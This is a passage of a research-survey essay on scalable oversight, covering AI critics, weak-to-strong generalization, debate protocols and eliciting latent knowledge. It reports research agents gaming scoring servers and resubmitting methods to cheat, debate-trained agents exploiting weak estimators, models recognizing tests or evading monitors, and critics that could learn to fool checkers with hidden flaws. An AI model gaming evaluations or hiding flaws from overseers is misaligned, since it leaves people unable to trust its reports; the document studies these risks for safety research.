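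The reviewers had also read the critique before they judged the answer, and it may have persuaded some of them that a harmless feature was a flaw. A cleaner design would show the critique to only a random half of the people who review flagged answers. If the other half also marked down about 24%, the critic would have picked out worse answers. If they marked down only 6%, reading the critique would account for the whole difference, but we still couldn't tell whether the critiques had informed the reviewers or misled them.

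Answering that question requires ground truth, which the audit lacked. The contractors' verdicts were the only measure of the critic's success, and the critic could influence them. The same problem affects a related finding. When the team prioritized answers whose critiques had scored highest with CriticGPT's reward model, reviewers were more likely to find a problem and less likely to report an invented one. This is encouraging, but people again decided which problems were invented.

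### Critics used outside their training tasks

Later studies of critics on unfamiliar tasks have better ground truth because the new tasks are also checkable. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), two critics trained on the same question-answering dataset in different settings, then advised other models on three new sets of tasks. When advising the larger of two base models, one critic raised its success rate from 50.3% to 58.1% on simulated retail tasks and from 74.4% to 78.1% on airline tasks. The other lowered that model's success rate on the third set from 48.8% to 44.5%. If the new tasks had lacked correct answers, nobody would have known that the second critic did harm.

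*Critique-RL* (2025) tested a critic on mathematics questions from outside its training data. With the critic's help, a small reasoning model's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 30.4%. The critic also helped a model about ten times its size, though the gains were smaller than for small models. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trained a model to critique code, and its scores on logic puzzles rose by an average of 6.1 points. However, a model can get better at solving puzzles without its critiques becoming more useful to a reader.

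Critics also exist for tasks without checkable answers, but scores on these tasks depend on a judge's opinion. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trained critics for creative writing and long research answers, and one of its main tests used a small GPT-4o model as the judge. Such a judge may detect when a critic improves an essay, but it may also give a higher score to an essay that has only become more like those it tends to score highly.

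So the studies with reliable scores test transfer from one checkable task to another, and the studies of fuzzy tasks lack reliable scores.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Critics are meant to improve the overseer's judgement. Other researchers assume that the overseer will make mistakes and test whether a stronger model trained on the overseer's labels can still learn to do the task correctly. If it can, people could train models on tasks for which they have only unreliable labels.

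Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment. The researchers train a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, mistakes included. They then train a much stronger model, the student, on those flawed labels. Finally, they train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, which shows how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

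PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

where the ceiling is the score of the copy that trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.23. A student that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher.

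Students almost always outperformed the weaker models that taught them. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model can already do the task, so the teacher only has to indicate which task it is. Adding a training term that favored the student's own confident predictions when they conflicted with the labels raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the most widely separated teacher and student.

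Results were much worse on data for training ChatGPT's reward models, where the student had to predict which answer people would prefer. This task is the closest in the study to oversight. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on it. When the teacher was far weaker than the student, accuracy rose at first and then fell well before the student had seen all the data once, because the student had begun to learn the teacher's mistakes too.

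Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment may be easier than the real problem. Future models will probably predict human behavior very well, so they may learn to reproduce human errors more easily than these students learned to reproduce a small model's. The students had also been trained on much text by people who could do the tasks well, so the relevant knowledge was easy to bring out. A superhuman model may have acquired some of its knowledge without being trained on human demonstrations of it.

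### Agents that search for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported that AI agents had nearly closed the gap in one such experiment. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

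In critic training, one of those four methods, the researchers trained the strong model to write critiques that would help the weak teacher judge. This directly tested critics as a source of labels. The best result of the four methods was 0.23, so critic training recovered less than a quarter of the gap. However, this is poor evidence about human overseers, because the weak teacher was a very small model.

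Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. The best method reached a PGR of 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000. The agents had no access to the labels, but they could submit predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked.

Many of their methods compared the student's answers with one another. One that reached 0.93 used the fact that the order of two answers should not affect which is better. Writing p(A > B) for the probability the model gives to answer A being better, it should be true that

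p(A > B) = 1 − p(B > A)

when the model sees the same pair in the opposite order. If the model gives A a 90% chance when A comes first, but gives B an 80% chance when B comes first, it is partly responding to position. The agents' method adjusted the model so that its predictions were both confident and consistent in this sense, which it could check without any labels. But a model that always prefers the longer answer passes the same check perfectly.

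The researchers next applied two of the agents' best chat methods to mathematics and code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to that method's heavy reliance on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code. They could identify the failure because they had labels for code. Without those labels, the method's success on chat and mathematics would have looked like a good reason to trust it.

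A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. The tested method used the strong model's own preferences to estimate which of the weak labels were wrong, but on the production data those preferences were too faint to correct any labels. The researchers suspected that they had failed to elicit what the model knew, since they had only asked it to reply "A" or "B" without reasoning first.

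The agents also gamed the score by exploiting the scoring system and accidental patterns in the data, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but even honest agents could keep methods that scored well by chance. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited submissions their test set was in effect part of the search. The agents had not used mathematics to develop the best method, so its 0.94 on that task is better evidence for it than its 0.97 on chat.

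Anthropic hopes that a method that works across many domains could eventually train models to judge other models' work on fuzzy tasks, such as planning a research project. This is reasonable, and the results on mathematics make it a little more plausible. But the agents improved because they could use a score to see which ideas worked, and nobody has the correct labels needed to calculate such a score for research planning.

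### Ten measurable alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

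For each failure, three to five benchmarks supplied the score. On each benchmark, the researchers measured

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. This resembles the PGR, except that the ceiling is perfection instead of a well-trained model. They then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which punishes uneven progress. A method that closes 80% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53%, but its geometric mean is zero.

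By this measure, the share of the distance that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, where a model exploits a stand-in for its goal instead of doing what the user wants. For deception, the share was 82%.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the untrained model in almost all of the open-ended conversations that Petri, an automated auditing tool, used to provoke bad behavior. But agents that optimized only one benchmark did not find a method that generalized. If critics behave similarly, a critic that learns from several kinds of error should transfer better than one that learns mostly from planted bugs, as CriticGPT did.

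The agents' methods also beat the best of 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on every failure for which the researchers had proposed an idea. The comparison favors the agents, because each researcher had up to eight hours and submitted an idea without seeing its score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Monitoring found that the agents cheated in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

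In another experiment the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the distance to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, after the full training, closed 72%. A weaker model can evidently do useful work on a stronger one, but Sonnet did not have to judge whether Opus was safe, because the audit scored every attempt.

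Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because a benchmark could show whether a fix worked, without relying on fallible human judgement. They therefore don't expect their conclusions to carry over automatically to research that is hard to supervise. Anthropic adds that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Jan Leike has argued that progress on measurable problems may be enough, but these experiments covered only measurable problems, so they can't support or undermine that view.

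### From easy tasks to hard ones

The methods above use flawed labels on a hard task. Another approach, called easy-to-hard generalization, is to train on an easier task with correct labels and hope that the skill carries over. An example would be training a critic on planted bugs and then having it review a research plan.

Bowkis and colleagues describe such cases as a pair of tasks. The true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the training task might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Both require understanding what makes models behave as they do, so skill at one could well help with the other. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, a model can become excellent at predicting their results while learning little about honesty.

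Some people expect that training on more and more checkable tasks will eventually produce good judgement everywhere, and they point out that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that models probably learned to write from direct feedback on writing and similar tasks, since people can usually tell which of two paragraphs is better even though writing is a fuzzy task.

An experiment from the same month fits this reply. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model in different ways on the same number of prompts. One copy solved mathematics problems, and a program rewarded correct final answers. Another responded to open-ended requests, and a reward model based on human preferences scored its responses.

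| | Mathematics (MATH500) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Trained on mathematics with an answer checker | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Trained on conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on conversation improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved conversation less than training on conversation did. More checkable data did not seem to help either, since another model trained on 46 times as many prompts from many subjects, all with reference answers, scored 30.3% on conversation. This evidence is limited because the conversation scores came from a language model that compared pairs of replies, and because the models learned to answer requests, not to criticize answers. Still, the results suggest that feedback on fuzzy tasks teaches something that checkable tasks leave out,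 though such feedback is useful only when the people who give it can tell good from bad.

### Three stress tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct warning about easy-to-hard methods. Unsupervised elicitation means getting a model to report what it takes to be true without giving it any correct labels. Earlier work had found that both unsupervised elicitation and easy-to-hard methods did well on standard datasets. Canavan and colleagues suspected that those datasets were too tidy, so they built new ones with three problems they expected in real use.

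The experiments tested two families of methods on Llama 3.1, a set of models from 2024. Some methods only prompted the model, for instance by giving it its own earlier answers as examples. Others used a probe, a simple formula that computes a truth score for each statement from the model's internal activity. One kind of probe looks for a pattern in that activity that gives a claim and its negation confident and opposite scores. Another, the easy-to-hard probe, was trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

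A probe that looks for confident and opposite scores can find a property that stands out more than truth. Truth fits this pattern, but so does whether some person agrees with a claim. To test this, the researchers took school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because those features stand out less to the model.

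The problem was worse when the competing feature was already in the data. The researchers took political statements that fact-checkers had rated and asked which were factually correct. Almost every method gave labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The exceptions were methods that combined many probes. In a similar test with online comments, most methods gave labels that matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

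Someone who wants to detect malicious code will have plenty of harmless code and few attacks to learn from. Canavan and colleagues used sets of computer command sequences in which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75.

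The easy-to-hard probe was the exception. Although it was trained only on comparisons of numbers, it scored 0.87 on the larger Llama model, so training on a trivially checkable task transferred to one that matters for safety. On the smaller model, it scored just 0.67.

The researchers mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about how things ought to be, which have no definite answer. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low truth scores and leave the political claims in the middle. Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions well, but all of them spread the political claims about as widely as the solutions. A user who trusted the extreme scores would therefore have treated many matters of opinion as clearly true or false.

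Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first combined many probes, in the hope that some would track the truth. The second trained a probe on the easy labeled task and the hard unlabeled one together. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably.

The study did not test methods that retrain the model, nor did it test the weak-to-strong methods that Burns and Wen used, and some of its datasets are artificial. It did not test critics either, but they could plausibly have similar problems. A critic of research plans could object to a method because it is unfashionable rather than because it is faulty. A critic that has seen mostly sound work may miss a rare, deliberate flaw, and one that can't tell a mistake from a matter of opinion will object to both with equal confidence. An overseer can at least read a critique and reject its reasoning, which isn't possible with a bare truth score,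 but this helps only on points the overseer can evaluate.

The researchers could see all these failures because they had kept the correct labels for a final test. Canavan and colleagues stress that in real use a method could fail silently. If someone used a failing method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice, its labels would look like those of a method that worked.

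### Scoring a critic when nobody has the labels

Together, these experiments make it likely that some of a critic's skill carries over to tasks outside its training, but they also show that transfer is uneven. A method can improve results on mathematics and worsen them on code, and two critics trained on the same dataset can have opposite effects on a third task. A developer therefore can't infer from a critic's record on code how well it will review a safety argument, even if there is good reason to expect it to be better than having no critic.

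Hiding labels from the model is different from not having them. Each term in the PGR formula requires correct labels, as do the accuracy figures in the stress tests. On a fuzzy task where human judgement is systematically wrong, a student with a PGR of 0.97 and one that has copied all of its teacher's mistakes would both agree fairly well with the available labels. They would differ mainly on the cases the teacher got wrong, and no one would know which cases those were.

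Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to deal with this. Researchers could develop a theory of generalization good enough to predict when a skill will transfer, or they could get better at evaluating the true task, perhaps with scalable oversight. But critics are themselves a tool of scalable oversight, so using them to judge whether critics' skill has transferred would assume part of the answer.

They also suggest tests in which the labels exist but the model can't have seen them. One uses research projects that finished after the model's training cutoff. Such a test might show a critic the plan for a completed study, ask what is wrong with it, and compare the critic's objections with what the study's team later discovered. This would be closer to a hard fuzzy task than finding planted bugs is. The record of a finished project is still an imperfect answer key, since a flawed plan sometimes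 succeeds by luck and a team may never discover its worst mistake.

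## Theoretical arguments about judging a more capable system

Experiments that need an answer key can't test oversight of a system more capable than every expert, so the case that such oversight can work has to rest partly on theory. This theory includes mathematics with explicit assumptions and informal arguments about what training is likely to produce.

### Is it easier to judge work than to do it?

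Using critics for oversight assumes that evaluation is easier than generation. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* contains Leike's fullest case for this. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that many problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find. Companies judge their employees' work in a small fraction of the time it takes to do. Leike's example from research is NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours judging it. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

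That percentage needs a baseline. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree on

0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%

of them. The real committees did better, so their short reviews contained some information. But agreement is not accuracy, because two committees can like the same bad paper.

Leike also listed exceptions. It is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is yours. Shoppers would need a laboratory to test dietary supplements, which often lack the benefits or even the ingredients their sellers claim.

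Leike has also distinguished a weak version of the claim from a much stronger one. In the weak version, people with AI help are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at producing them with the same help. In the strong version, people never accept a bad proposal, though they may reject some good ones, since a model can always write more. Leike thought the strong version was probably false, and pointed out that ordinary RLHF would be enough if it were true.

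The weak version is easier to believe, but it leaves open whether people can check the work in the time they have. Suppose a team would need ten years to write a sound plan for aligning a superintelligence and two years to check one. Checking would be five times faster, but a team that had to decide within a month would still be guessing.

Most of Leike's examples also involve people who were trying to do good work. Evaluation gets much harder when an author, or the training process behind a model, has made a bad answer look good. Leike acknowledges this and gives the example of someone planting a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick could read every line of the training code and approve it. Running suspicious code to see what it does may also be unsafe, and Leike concedes that rewriting the code from scratch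 could then be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

Leike replied that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would struggle too, because nobody who found a solution could convince anyone else. This is a good reason to expect people to recognize many honest proposals, but a weaker one to expect them to reject dishonest ones, since scientists rarely have to assume that a colleague chose every line to pass their review.

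### Debate and the single disputed step

One response is debate, the method used in several of the experiments with weaker judges. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the proposal on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

Their example is a dispute between two debaters, Alice and Bob, about a count of prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose that Alice claims there are seven. Alice must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half where the count is false:

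| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12 and 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime and 16 is not | 15 |

The judge adds a few small numbers, sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. If a total is false, the total for at least one of its halves must be false too, so Alice must end on a false claim. Each split halves the range, so a dispute about a million numbers takes only about 20 splits.

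In the general result, as in the plan behind critics, a model proposes x and a critic objects with y. A judge working alone can settle the problems in P, those that a fast program can solve, and a judge who checks a proposed x can settle those in NP. Each further turn adds another level of problems. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of that length, however long it takes.

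The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes that the judge is an efficient program that makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

Later work found that the judge needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, had Alice write out a whole computation and Bob point to one faulty step. For a computation with s elementary steps, the judge has to read at most

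log₂(s) + 3

bits. With a million steps, this is about 23 bits. Twenty of them say where the disputed step is, and the other three are its two inputs and its output. The proof again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it shows that the judge's time need not be the bottleneck if Bob can always find the faulty step.

Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who already believes a falsehood may reject a debater's refutation of it. A debate also follows one line of argument, while many judgements weigh several kinds of evidence, and some expert reasoning uses concepts that the judge doesn't have. Irving later noted that systematic human bias can break debate's theoretical guarantee before anyone trains a model, because the theory treats human answers to the simplest questions as true. If people are consistently wrong about those questions, even perfect play leads to the wrong conclusion.

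### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could always choose the correct half in the prime-counting game because he had unlimited computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments with debaters who lacked that power. People debated physics questions in front of human judges, and a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

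Their simplest illustration is a number so large that neither debater can find its factors. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without revealing a factor, so both debaters know it has factors. Alice still claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these statements must be false, but Bob doesn't know which. If Bob could always tell, repeating the process would reveal a factor, and nobody has a fast way to find one.

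Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain why the test works. But they could construct similar arguments for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater asserts a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then repeats the process. Every false claim that survives becomes an assumption for later claims, and no single claim looks unreasonable.

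An honest argument can look much like a dishonest one. Both may be long, with many steps where an error could ruin the argument, and in both cases one debater says that the argument is sound while the other says that it contains an error somewhere. Every step the judge inspects in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

The judge could check steps at random. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 100 finds the error only 10% of the time. If 30 are wrong, checking 100 finds at least one error about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

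*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that each extra check gives a fallible judge another chance to reject a true claim. If a reviewer mistakenly rejects 1% of sound steps, and an argument fails if any step is rejected, a flawless argument passes 100 checks only 37% of the time.

Judging a system's conclusions may become harder as the system becomes more capable. A model can reach a conclusion quickly using concepts it has learned from data, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the same computation may be too long for the model to write out in steps a person can judge. Similarly, human experts can be justifiably sure of many things they could not prove step by step to a layperson.

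Leike replied that people can reject whatever they cannot check. If a model writes code that depends on a number being prime, and can give no evidence that it is, the critic can point out the missing evidence and people can discard the code. They can do this whether the model was deceptive or had a reliable intuition that it couldn't explain, so they would lose some correct work. Leike thought this loss might be acceptable in alignment research, which doesn't have to compete in a market. However, people have to notice that the evidence is missing, and an obfuscated argument appears to supply it.

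### Replacing objections with probabilities

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offered a way for an honest debater with limited computing power to win. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For a large change to a program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gets around this problem by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now only estimates how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. A person judges the last subclaim. Alice gains points by correctly predicting how Bob's estimates differ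 from the later estimates and from the final human verdict.

Suppose that Alice supports a false conclusion with four subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither model knows which. Bob can say that each has a 75% chance of being true but that one of them must be false, so the argument fails. If Alice picks one at random and calls 75% too low, Alice gains 0.25 points if it is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. The average gain is

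0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Alice therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, in general, an honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's expected reward low without needing too much more computing power than she has.

An honest Alice needs more favorable conditions to win. She must know the answer to every subclaim that might come up, and the argument must be stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed and preferably small number.

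For example, suppose that 80 of 120 studies find that a drug works. Critics would have to overturn 20 of the 80 to remove the majority. If they overturned 20 at random, each favorable study would have a 1/4 chance of being overturned and the majority would certainly disappear, so ρ is 4. But in a proof with 100 steps that must all be correct, one error at an unknown step invalidates the proof while giving each step only a 1/100 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

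When Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects the conclusion even if it is true. This is safer than accepting a false conclusion, but it excludes many long chains of reasoning.

The guarantees also require a lot of computation and may provide only a small reward for honesty. Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, so each additional subclaim per level makes it at least eight times as large. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096 of a point, which could be hard to distinguish from noise in training.

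Three of the paper's authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, and the July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that introduced the protocol, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for such methods.

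The theorem describes the best strategies in the game, but training may not find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that agents that learned to play prover-estimator games ended up exploiting weaknesses in the estimator or sending messages with no useful information. The result does not contradict the theorem, but it means a developer would need separate evidence that training had reached the kind of play the theorem describes.

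### Critiques of critiques

A simpler proposal is to have people judge critiques instead of answers, then critiques of those critiques, and so on. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggested that each level is easier to judge than the one before. A long proof may be hard to review, but a reader can use a critique of it to find which steps to look at.

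They tested this with 32 college graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some answered the questions. Others read two answers and wrote a critique with their own answer, and others did the same after reading two such critiques. The last column below controls for effort by combining several first-level critics' answers by vote.

| Share correct | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote of several critiques |
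|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66% | 83% | 91% | 87% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 79% | 84% | 84% |
| Visual puzzles | 65% | 75% | 80% | 77% |
| Civil service exam | 70% | 84% | 86% | 85% |
| English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 61% |

Accuracy rose at each level of critique, and participants usually needed no more time. But voting alone produced most of the same gain. The largest advantage over voting was four percentage points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. These results support the claim that reading other people's reasoning helps, but they are weak evidence that a second level of critique helps more than extra first-level critiques.

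In another experiment, the same people judged a more capable model, Qwen2.5-72B. On hard mathematics questions, they scored 44% alone and the model scored 63%. They reached 69% after reading its answers, 70% after also reading its critiques, and 66% after reading its critiques of critiques. People therefore outscored the model, but the critiques and the critiques of critiques added little or nothing. The questions had answer keys, and the gap between the people and the model was modest.

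When models performed every level themselves, they had trouble recovering from shared mistakes. If the critics at one level all miss the same flaw, the critics at the next level have no dispute to settle. When both initial answers were wrong, a smaller Qwen model found the right answer about 1% of the time, and higher levels of critique did not help.

### Two critics with the same record

All of these methods reward a critic for what a judge accepts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), asked what a model learns from such rewards. They imagined a vault in which a thief has stolen a diamond and tampered with the security camera. A model that controls the vault may have the information that the diamond is gone. If people train the model to answer questions about the vault, it could learn to report either what happened or what a person watching the camera would believe.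 The two answers are the same whenever the camera is accurate.

A critic has the same ambiguity. It may report what is wrong with an answer, or it may report whatever a checker would confirm. These two kinds of critic behave identically on every task where checks reveal the truth, so we can't tell from a critic's record on those tasks which kind it is.

Bayes' rule shows what follows. For any test result,

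new odds = old odds × P(result if truthful) / P(result if predictor)

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1 and both critics succeed on 95% of checkable tasks. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so they stay at 1 to 1 after any number of successes.

The successes do count against a third possibility, that the critic is guessing. If a guesser succeeds half the time, each success multiplies the odds in favor of a competent critic by 1.9, and ten successes by about 600. A record on code can therefore be excellent evidence that the critic is competent without providing any evidence about which of the two competent critics it is.

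To tell a truthful critic from a predictor, researchers need a test whose answers are hidden from the trainers and from any checks they use. Suppose an outside team plants flaws that those checks cannot confirm. If a truthful critic reports such a flaw 80% of the time and a predictor does so 20% of the time, each reported flaw multiplies the odds that the critic is truthful by 4. Starting from even odds, three reported flaws in a row raise them to 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%.

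The outside team still has to know the truth, so it can run this test only on tasks that somebody understands. The test also fails if the predictor can detect that someone will be able to confirm the flaw, because the predictor will then report the flaw too. Some recent models have become better at recognizing tests or evading monitors. Leike raised a similar worry in the 2023 talk, that a model might be better than people at identifying which tasks people can check and behave well only on those.

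Filan put a version of this argument to Leike in the 2023 podcast *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Training might produce critiques that only sound good. People who used them would get better at finding things that sound like flaws, and would then train the next critic on those. Leike called this an important concern and suggested deliberately training a deceptive model to see whether oversight catches it. He also wanted "validation" methods that developers never train on, such as examining a model's internal workings.

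Leike also suggested measuring how often a model fails to mention flaws it can recognize, as Saunders and colleagues had done. Filan objected that the model might learn to recognize only what seems like a flaw to people. Leike answered that people can check the stated reason why a planted flaw makes an answer worse, but conceded that this is not truly ground truth.

A more hopeful reply is that the odds may favor the truthful critic from the start. Training tends to find simple solutions, and a truthful critic may be simpler than a predictor because it only has to report what the model already represents. A predictor also has to work out what the checker will notice and believe. In a related argument about detection, Leike said that training should find any simple function of a model's internal activity that separates good answers from bad. If the predictor takes ten more bits to describe,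 and each bit halves its prior probability, the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favor of the truthful critic, and successes on checkable tasks don't change them.

But a predictor of what people believe might be simpler than a truthful critic. A model trained on human text has already learned a lot about what people believe, while a truthful critic may have to translate unfamiliar concepts into human terms. That translation could become longer as models become more capable.

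The checkers' mistakes also favor the predictor, because when they systematically reject a true criticism, training penalizes the truthful critic and rewards the predictor. If each such case is four times as likely under the predictor, five of them cancel the truthful critic's 1,024-to-1 advantage. Careful labels are therefore important even if simplicity favors honesty, and systematic mistakes are to be expected on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

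### Training against a critic

The arguments so far mostly concern whether a judge can recognize a flaw. Training adds pressure, because it makes whatever passes more common.

Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts at a hard task are correct, 10% contain a flaw that the critic cannot see, and 85% contain a visible flaw. The critic passes 15% of the attempts, and a third of those are correct. If training removes the visible flaws and leaves the other two kinds of attempt in the same proportion, the critic passes every answer. Correct answers rise from 5% to 33% of the total, but answers with hidden flaws also rise, from 10% to 67%, and the perfect pass rate does not reveal them.

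The result will be better if correct answers are easier to produce than hidden flaws, and worse if the reverse is true. On a checkable task, developers can measure which is happening. *Alignment is not solved* compares training models that people no longer understand to "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust", where developers would keep raising a score without being able to confirm what it measures.

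Irving and colleagues saw errors concentrate in this way in a small experiment. The judge, a program, had to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its lit pixels. With random pixels it was right 59.4% of the time, and its mistakes were spread fairly widely. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The lies that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, probably because the debaters could reveal only lit pixels, so the honest one could not show that part of an 8 was missing. Most of the errors that remained under debate were in places where the rules prevented a refutation.

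Developers can also create pressure by choosing critics that pass a test, even if they never train on it. Suppose a predictor has a 20% chance of passing a hidden test by luck. A developer who discards each critic that fails and trains another has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass in ten attempts, even if all ten critics are predictors. Leike's validation methods are informative only if developers limit how often they use the results to choose critics.

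One remedy is to keep training the critic along with the model, so that it learns to find new kinds of flaws as they appear. Debate does this automatically, but Irving and colleagues warned that training could cycle. Both models might become honest and lose the ability to point out lies. One could then start lying again and win for a while.

Another remedy is to audit a random sample of the work thoroughly. Leike wanted every task done by a highly capable system to have some chance of being supervised, so that the system could not predict which tasks would go unexamined. This deters flaws that routine review would miss but a thorough audit would reveal.

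Neither remedy helps with flaws that the judge cannot recognize even after someone points them out. A critic that reports such a flaw gets no reward, because the judge rejects the objection, and continued training will teach the critic to report something else. A more capable critic has the same problem unless it can break the objection into claims that the judge can check.

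## Tasks the studies leave out, and the dispute over their importance

In every test of judgement described so far, the researchers had some way to find the correct answer. Nobody has a way to do this for much of the work that people hope to oversee with AI critics, such as deciding whether a new model is safe to release. Some researchers think that people can work around most of these uncheckable tasks. Others think that the success of oversight depends on them.

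### Six obstacles to checking

The word "fuzzy" covers several obstacles, and removing one may leave the others in place.

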